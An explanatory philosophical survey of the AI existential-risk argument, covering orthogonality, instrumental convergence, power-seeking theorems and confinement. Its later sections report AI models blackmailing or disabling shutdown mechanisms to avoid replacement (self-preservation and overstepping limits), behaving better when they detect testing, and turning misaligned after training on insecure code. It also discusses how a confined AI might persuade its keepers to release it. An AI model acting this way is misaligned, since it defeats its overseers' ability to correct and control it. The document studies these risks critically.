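Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows that two more assumptions are needed to conclude that a superintelligence would discover these truths and behave well. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls moral realism and these two assumptions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

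Each part of the argument has support among specialists in metaethics. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings a motive or a reason to act on it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

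Someone who holds both views must also assume that the moral motive is strong enough to prevail. Many internalists think that other motives can defeat a moral one, or that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. The motive must also arise early enough, since a machine might concentrate on engineering and dismantle the planet before it took up ethics. Häggström thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, but he considers it highly uncertain how often, and suspects that this may depend on its design.

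The moral truth would also have to favour human survival. According to Häggström, Bostrom considers in his 2014 book what would follow if maximising pleasure were the right thing to do. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the optimum. For the case in which people could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom proposed a compromise in which they would hand over nearly all of the accessible universe and keep the Milky Way.

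Dung concentrates on the link between knowledge and motive. His example is amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory, perhaps well enough to teach it, but are completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that an amoralist's "I ought to" expresses a genuine moral judgement, because a genuine one would motivate. Internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

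A philosopher can define moral knowledge, or even intelligence, so that nothing has it without having good motives, but the definition doesn't change what any machine will do. Under such a definition, a machine with superhuman skill at science, strategy and writing ethics papers might not count as superintelligent, but people would have just as much reason to fear it.

The philosopher Peter Railton's idea is more promising because it concerns how minds learn. According to Dung, Railton suspects that becoming sensitive to the moral features of a situation is fundamentally connected to becoming sensitive to evidence. If so, it would be hard to remove the moral sensitivity without damaging general intelligence. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral goals, since a machine could reason very well about what it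 ought to do and not care. That is a good answer if Railton is talking only about ability. But a creature that responds to moral features may also be motivated by them, and Railton could be right that systems which learn as people do usually turn out that way. In that case, bad superintelligences would be possible but uncommon, and the orthogonality thesis would be true but much less alarming.

Human history is unclear evidence about whether intelligence leads to good moral values. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists some scientists who did evil things, including Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, and notes that few scientists have ever been in a position to show what evil they were capable of. More examples of either kind would reveal little about machines, since all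 these scientists had human brains and grew up among people. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that people still commonly expect intelligence to bring good values, usually through an unspoken assumption that better performance will make AI safer.

### Petersen's route to a good machine

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues for a benign superintelligence without assuming moral realism. He relies largely on claims that Bostrom already accepts, starting with the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long or if nobody has any paper left to clip. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

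It is puzzling, however, how a machine could learn a final goal. A machine can learn that mining is a good means by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. But if it corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the standard is coherence, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal.

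He then argues that a coherent machine would take other people's goals into account. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there may be no fact about whether the program that makes a plan is the same individual as the one that carries it out. The goal continues, passing from one program to its successors. Petersen says that a machine that expects its successors to serve its purposes should see that its designers built it to serve theirs. It can work out that they wanted paperclips in order to clip paper. There is no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and other people's either, so the machine ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which is at least close to ethical reasoning.

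Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what one's makers wanted to wanting it too. People understand that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and many of them use contraception without feeling incoherent. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what its designers intended and treat it as a fact about history. Petersen can answer that his machine has no finished goal of its own yet, so it needs some way to fill the gaps. But coherence alone doesn't require it to fill them with its makers' intentions. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's suggestion that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

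The argument works much better for a machine that its designers have built to find out what they meant. In that case, it describes a way to make a superintelligence good through its design rather than its intelligence. Petersen also makes an exception for a simple goal that someone could specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and people "would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought this was high enough to affect how much money people should spend on the problem, but much too low for them to stop worrying about it.

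### Is the argument invalid?

Müller and Cannon object instead that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, while in the premise about goals it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has supplied.

Müller and Cannon base their argument on what they call frames. A chess program only searches for good moves on a board of 64 squares, so it can be superhuman at chess and still harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it could win more often with extra computing power, a secure electricity supply or no living opponents. It would have to step outside the frame of the game and consider what else is relevant. But they argue that a system that can do this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it.

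Müller and Cannon imagine a program that plays Go, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They apparently do not expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

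Intelligence too narrow to examine goals seems too narrow to threaten humanity, while a machine with broad enough intelligence to be a threat seems able to examine its goals and change them, as people sometimes do. A defender could avoid this dilemma by saying that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to examine. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on such a controversial view should say so and argue for it.

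Häggström answers that a machine can examine its goals without changing them. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. Because its current goal is still to maximise paperclips, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the old goal will nearly always lead to more. In one exception Häggström describes, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser takes up ecosystem preservation, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

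He also explains what it means for a thought to be available to a machine. AlphaGo+++ can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, but whether it accepts the claim depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, in which case an intelligent machine will reject it. If "bad" means "causes suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree and carry on, because it cares about neither. Only a moral truth that motivates everyone who grasps it would change what the machine does, and that is again a lot to ask.

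One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general has a wider frame than the soldier, but she gives up the battle for the sake of the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether the war is just. An agent can therefore widen its frame a great deal and still serve a fixed goal.

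The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal could not really have been to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

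When the original paper came out, its authors also asked for criticism online and got plenty of it. Several readers made versions of the same point, that the orthogonality thesis does not stop a machine from considering any thought and implies only that the thought need not move it. Another noted that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely *would*. The two philosophers called this important and allowed that their opponents might not need the stronger claim. They also offered a tighter version of the argument:

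1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk.
2. There is such a prospect.
3. So there is an existential risk.

This argument is valid. The objection is now a doubt about line 2, about whether a system could be intelligent enough to escape control whatever its goals were.

The charge of invalidity therefore fails. "Intelligence" can mean skill at every intellectual task, including ethical reasoning, in both premises, because an agent can be good at ethical reasoning without wanting to be ethical. But Müller and Cannon can still fairly ask whether real machines would keep their goals. Häggström's argument is convincing for an agent that judges everything by one explicit goal, including proposals to change that goal. People are not like that, and he suggests that they revise their goals partly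 because they don't clearly know what they want. A machine with half-formed and conflicting aims might revise them too.

That does not guarantee that it would revise them for the better. As one of the online critics remarked, an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both grow much more intelligent without either coming to prefer the other's country. Häggström mentions a compatible possibility, that reflection might lead machines towards a limited number of stable goals, more than the single one that a hopeful moral realist expects but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. The goals a machine ended up with would then depend on the goals it started with, and developers would have to learn which starting goals lead to good ones.

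### How trained models get their values

These arguments are mostly about how intelligence would affect the goal of a hypothetical machine that has a clear final goal. Current systems get whatever goals they have from training, not from a goal their developers wrote down.

Dung thinks that reinforcement learning supports the orthogonality thesis, because developers can choose almost any reward, even a silly one, and train a system to excel at collecting it. The boat that circled endlessly for points, for example, was good at something nobody wanted. He adds that perhaps only certain rewards can produce the ability to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, which would limit the goals that a superintelligence could have. It is also unclear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in some other way.

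The system that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters had learned a habit that didn't match the reward its trainers chose. So a developer who controls a system's reward may still not control its goal. This makes surprising goals more likely, whether or not it supports the thesis that all goals are possible.

Training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with code that contained a security flaw. The answers did not mention the flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned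 answers to these questions.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Evidently it mattered that the model was learning to harm somebody who had asked for help, and it seems to have generalised from that to a broader sort of bad character. In later tests by the same group, the rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a more capable model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers traced much of the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona", and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

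The experiments bear more on the claim about likelihood than on the thesis itself. They show that a fairly small change in training can make a capable model behave much worse without first making it less intelligent, and that GPT-4.1's greater ability did not prevent this. That is some evidence against the view that good conduct comes automatically with intelligence. But neither model was a superintelligence, and it isn't clear that a model has a final goal at all if it answers most questions normally and only a few monstrously.

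In one respect, the results even count against the idea that goals can be adjusted freely. The researchers trained the model in one bad habit, writing insecure code, and it developed several others they had not intended, as if the traits were linked. If good traits are linked too, developers might not need to specify every human value separately, and the orthogonality thesis would be a poor guide to what training usually produces. Developers would still have to produce the right set of traits, and the insecure code results show how easily they could produce the wrong one.

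## Power as a means to most goals

A machine with strange goals is dangerous only if those goals give it reason to do things that harm people. The argument from instrumental convergence is meant to show that most goals would give it such reasons.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. He thought that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this helps to win chess games. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless something counteracted them. Bostrom generalised the idea in his 2012 paper. He called a value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide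 range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's goals is on the list for the reason Häggström gave in the paperclip maximiser case.

Neither paper says much about power, but later writers usually state the thesis in terms of it. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most items on such lists are forms of power or ways of getting it.

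### Money and bank robbery

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. For most goals, power would help an agent to achieve them.
2. Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Most intelligent agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anybody wants to rule the world, and he thinks this is only partly because they expect to fail; most people also find the prospect unappealing. The argument for catastrophe needs the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity, but the usual statements of instrumental convergence support only the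 claim that power is useful.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar point about cost. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. Some people have replied that a superintelligence would find power much easier to get. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only half right. How much an hour's delay matters does depend on what the agent wants, but the agent's chance of failing depends mostly on its ability, and a more capable machine would fail less often.

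The obvious weakness of the bank example is that Thorstad is a decent person and the machine may not be. But he complains that defenders have to show this, and that they would have to show a great deal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. A little concern for people might be enough to restrain a machine if destroying them would gain it little, but might not be if it would gain a lot.

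The informal case for expecting such bad goals is that training goes wrong, as it did with the boat that circled for points and the system that hoarded shields. Thorstad accepts that faults like these will persist to some degree and may escape notice. But a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs that concern. He finds no example of training going wrong on anything like that scale.

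Even the claim that power is useful may need more argument than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that the claim requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts support any dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuition with proof. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future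 count almost as much as rewards now.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the total over all future steps into something like an average per step. If the agent is switched off for good and receives a reward of r at every step, V\* is r/(1 − γ) and the formula gives r. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average value of r is ½, so the off-state has a power of ½. An agent that can still choose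 among three states to settle in will pick the one with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages ¾, so the agent's power is ¾.

The theorem concerns which choices "most" reward functions favour. In a small example, an agent can either enter an off-state, which it can never leave, or go through a door and settle permanently in A, B or C. It maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four lasting states in 24 ways. In six of these, the off-state has the highest reward. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best state is A, B or C, so the agent avoids being switched off. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers, and for any random process that makes each state equally likely to be the best.

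The general proof works by swapping labels. If a reward assignment makes the off-state best, exchanging the rewards of the off-state and A makes A best. Each assignment that favours the off-state therefore has a partner that favours going through the door, and no two assignments share a partner, so the off-state is best in at most half of them. Swaps with B and C produce further assignments that favour the door, which brings the off-state's share below half. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour an action when, among all the relabellings of any reward function, at least as many favour that action as favour the alternative. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble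 the game's real scoring.

The proof does not depend on what shutdown means. An agent of this kind also tends not to stay forever in any other single state, such as standing idle at one spot in a room. Shutdown differs only in that the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that would rather end up elsewhere has to avoid entering it.

The result is also not a tautology. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually a mistake because it requires a detour. The route with more options has a power of ¾ and the other has ⅔, but the route with fewer options is the right choice for two thirds of reward assignments.

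They also acknowledge the theorem's limits. It covers perfect agents that can see the whole state of their world, but trained systems are rarely perfect and usually see only part of it. It counts every relabelling equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some relabellings are much more likely than others. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but they say that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

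### Dreamland

Thorstad calls one of his three objections to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe "premise shifting". The theorem most naturally supports the claim that an agent already bent on disempowering people would resist being switched off, but the argument needs to show that agents would be bent on this to begin with. The theorem's mention of power doesn't show this, because power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales would seek it too.

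A defender can answer that resistance to shutdown is already a failure of control, whatever the agent wants. An agent that expects people to switch it off also has a reason to weaken those people. These points make the theorem more relevant than Thorstad allows, but they don't show that the agent would disempower humanity. It might protect itself well enough by hiding a copy or making itself indispensable, and either could be much easier than taking over the world.

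The most original objection concerns whether designers could easily remove the danger. Thorstad replaces the off-state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Adding ten such states to the small case above gives 13 lasting states. If each is equally likely to be the best, the agent enters Dreamland in ten cases out of 13, or about 77%. With a thousand dream states, the figure would be 99.7%. The same reasoning that predicted the agent would avoid being switched off now predicts that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

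Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender two options. One is to accept the result, in which case engineers can solve the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But if the ten states count as one, the chance of entering Dreamland falls from 77% to 25%, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and the theorem doesn't determine which division is right.

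The second option is still the better one. A machine that wants paperclips has no use for a thousand kinds of sheep, but the states outside Dreamland differ in how many paperclips they contain. People will mostly build agents to change things in the outside world, since that is what they pay for, and such goals would usually make Dreamland as unattractive as shutdown. The prediction then holds, but only with an assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorem was originally attractive for seeming not to need.

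The remaining objection is that facts about relabelled rewards are, in Thorstad's phrase, motivationally inert. An agent acts on the values it has, not on those that would result from shuffling them. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives somebody who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

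The best reply, from Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), considers only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent has learned one of them. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. They reason that training settles how the agent values the states it met but leaves open how it values other states. Thorstad can deny this, since someone who has learned not to rob old ladies has usually also learned not to rob old men, without separate training. How far machines generalise in this way is a question for experiments.

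### What follows from knowing nothing about an agent's desires

Gallow grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what such an agent, which he calls Sia, would then probably do. If Sia's only desire were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would have no reason to hoard resources or improve her own mind, since either would delay the milk. But this is only one of infinitely many possible desires. To cover them all, Gallow assigns a random degree of satisfaction to each way the world could turn out. These degrees are independent of one another and have the same average for every world.

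Such an agent, facing a single decision between two options, is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. With three or more options, she is biased towards those with more predictable results. If an act is certain to lead to one particular world, Sia may love that world or hate it. If an act could lead to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability, her likes and dislikes mostly cancel out, and she will probably be lukewarm. If her random desires also follow a bell curve, the spread of her possible attitudes to an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for the certain act, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.1 for the act with a hundred possible results. Predictable acts are therefore more often her favourite, and also more often the one she likes least. The bias can be small. In an example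 with three options, her chances of picking each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow also finds biases towards keeping the agent's present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such. If anything, enhancing her mind leaves more to chance, because she can't know what a cleverer version of herself would choose. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. The bias towards keeping present desires is also in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

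Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results depend on sampling desires at random. The independence assumption matters especially, because anyone who wants paperclips will feel much the same about a world with a million of them and a world with a million and one, whereas under random, independent draws the desires for those two worlds are unrelated. Resources are useful because they let an agent move the world a long way in a direction it cares about, and an agent with patternless desires has no such direction. Gallow can fairly answer that he took the idea of random desires from the people he was criticising, but his results are still less informative about a machine with any recognisable purpose.

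Tarsney starts from similar ignorance about an agent's goals but is more sympathetic to the thesis. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some new ones. An agent with random final goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent gained some all-purpose resource, practically any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose it. Such an agent will also accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. From this last result, Tarsney concludes that agents would pursue power as well as find it useful, but the result doesn't establish how great a risk they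 would take.

But in many real choices an agent gains some options and loses others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out the outcome it likes least, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In the other it can raise the chance of its favourite to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, expects a value of 1 from excluding and ⅚ from promoting. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects ⅓ from excluding and ½ from promoting. Neither position simply gives more power than the other, and which one an agent prefers depends on how it values the outcomes.

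Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death, so survival can only add possibilities. Gallow includes the agent's choice in the description of a world, so a world in which Sia lives and does nothing differs from one in which she is dead, and she might happen to prefer the latter. Tarsney's description suits an agent that cares only about the final number of paperclips, while Gallow's suits one that may also care how things come about. The first kind of agent seems closer to what people usually have in mind when they worry about a single-minded machine.

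Tarsney's most useful result for the control problem concerns absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he considers could do better than having absolute power, and coming very close to it is nearly as good. The problem of ranking mixed options therefore matters much less for a machine that could take nearly complete control. In a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may predict very little. The thesis is therefore more worrying the more one expects AI to outstrip everyone else, which depends on the earlier dispute about how fast and how far AI will improve.

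One person's power, in his sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. They compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

### Maximisers and language agents

These results concern agents that choose perfectly by some consistent standard, usually expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The traditional reason for expecting advanced AI to work like this is that other agents can be exploited. For example, an agent that starts with an apple and prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple again, three pence poorer. Developers and competition should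 weed out systems that lose money in this way.

The philosopher Adam Bales, whose doubts Thorstad cites, thinks the argument fails. Avoiding every possible exploitation has drawbacks, including an enormous amount of calculation, and brings little benefit if nobody is in a position to exploit you. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences like the fruit buyer's, and plenty of them prosper. Bales also notes that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Even the fruit buyer might value having a carrot at noon and an apple at one o'clock. So if we knew only that a machine maximises expected utility, we could predict nothing about it until we knew what sort of things it valued.

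He allows that pressure to be competent might push AI towards something like expected utility maximisation, particularly in the situations it meets most often. The thesis about power needs little more than this, since even a shopkeeper with muddled preferences has a use for money. But the thesis then loses the precision of the theorems, which don't establish how strongly a muddled agent would want power or what it would give up to get it.

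Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the design of current AI makes the older worries less pressing. In a language agent, a person states an objective in ordinary words, a language model produces a plan, and other software carries it out and reports back. Nobody has to translate human values into a reward formula, because the model can already interpret words as people normally mean them. They conclude that such agents are easier to align than systems that learn their goals through reinforcement learning.

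Thorstad uses the same idea against a famous example of Stuart Russell's, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to reduce suffering.

The exchange is good evidence that language models do not interpret instructions like malicious genies, but weaker evidence about how they would act. A model can answer an ethical question correctly in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish and the tools to finish it. Developers have also relied increasingly on reinforcement learning to make language models better at long tasks, so language agents are less distinct from reward-seeking ones than they were in 2023.

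### Tests of self-preservation

Researchers have since put language agents into invented situations where harmful behaviour would protect them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as assistants at fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read and send email on its own. It then received information that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with its goal, along with material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

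The comparisons are more informative than the headline rates. The models almost never misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, but either one alone was enough to make some of them misbehave. These conditions threaten the two things Omohundro and Bostrom predicted agents would protect, their existence and their goals. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it.

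Anthropic conceded that the situations were contrived. They gave the models few harmless ways to succeed and placed the incriminating information prominently, and the company knew of no such case in real use. Models may also have treated the situation as a story that called for a dramatic next step. But a model that was merely playing along should have been at least as willing to blackmail when it thought nothing was at stake, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The researchers did not control what the model believed, however, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

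A group led by Christopher Summerfield at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Anthropic's study had controls, so the complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit it very well. The warning about interpretation still applies, because "self-preservation" names a motive and the experiment measured only behaviour.

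In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it. The rate reached 97% in some versions of the test. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment and suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

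On this explanation, the models resisted shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing their task, not because they were particularly attached to staying on. This is reassuring about their motives, but Omohundro said roughly the same of his chess robot, which would resist being turned off because it could then no longer play chess. It is more encouraging that a clear instruction solved the problem so easily, since a drive strong enough to support the claim about disempowerment should be much harder to override.

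Newer models do far better on the original test. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail in every run. By then the scenarios were well known, and newer models often notice when they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with noticing this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour increased moderately. So part of the improvement may be due to models behaving better when they notice they are being tested.

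Anthropic also found that training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations helped only a little, but helped much more if the examples also explained why the behaviour was good. If that result holds up, developers have a good deal of influence over what a model does when it has a chance to protect itself. That would fit both Thorstad's view that values learned in training are not drawn at random and Omohundro's expectation that the drives he described would appear only where nothing counteracted them.

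## Testing, confining and switching off a more capable machine

A machine that seeks power is dangerous only if people cannot stop it. People can test an ordinary machine before using it, keep it away from anything it might damage, and switch it off when it goes wrong. The fourth step of the standard argument is that these safeguards would be unreliable against a machine more capable than the people using them.

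Bostrom divides the remedies into two classes, which *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) sets out in a table. Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers might cut it off from the outside world, reward it only for cooperating, give it poor hardware or data, or install triggers that shut it down if it does something alarming. Motivation selection shapes what a system wants. Developers might program ethical rules into it, teach it to stay within narrow limits, have it work out better moral rules than they could write themselves, or enhance a mind that is already benign, such as a human one.

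Limiting a machine's abilities usually makes it less useful, and one too weak to do harm may be too weak to do the work people wanted. Shaping its motives avoids that problem, but developers then have to get the motives right and know that they have. Chalmers thought that an AI system without goals of its own, which only answers questions, might be a useful first step, but he expected somebody to build autonomous systems eventually. He also saw problems with shaping motives. A system that aims to fulfil human values might do so by changing what people value. And in a crisis, even a system with good values might have to build a powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right.

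### Confinement

Chalmers suggested creating the first AI and AI+ systems inside virtual worlds, where people could watch them in many situations before giving them access to the real one. Ideally nothing would leak out, and he called this ideal the "leakproof singularity". He then argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and even observing it lets out information that affects them. The observers can also release the system, and if it understood people well enough, it could persuade them to. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would.

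Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues cite it as showing that even a system that only answers questions could manipulate its keepers. A few games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that an AI's keepers may be easier to get past than the barriers around it.

Chalmers's remedy was to stop information from leaking in as well. The system should have no human texts to study and as few clues as possible that anybody designed its world. Language models are very far from this, because they learn from human writing.

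A confined machine has to affect people to be useful, but the effect can be narrow. If the machine could send out only mathematical proofs, and a simple program discarded any proof with a mistake in it, people would learn new theorems and the machine would have little opportunity to persuade anybody. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. Restrictions like these trade usefulness for safety to varying degrees, and most of what people want from a superintelligence, such as medicines or a growing business, would require loosening them to a more dangerous level.

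Chalmers still recommended imperfect confinement for the early stages. Systems around the human level would be much worse than a superintelligence at finding a way out, so people could probably study them for a while without giving them control over anything. Simulating a world takes a lot of computing power, which would slow any intelligence explosion inside it, and he thought this might not be a bad thing. If the systems turned out badly, people could leave them isolated. Switching them off might be "a form of genocide" if they were conscious, but people could slow the simulation down while working on something better. If the systems turned out well, people could remove the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication.

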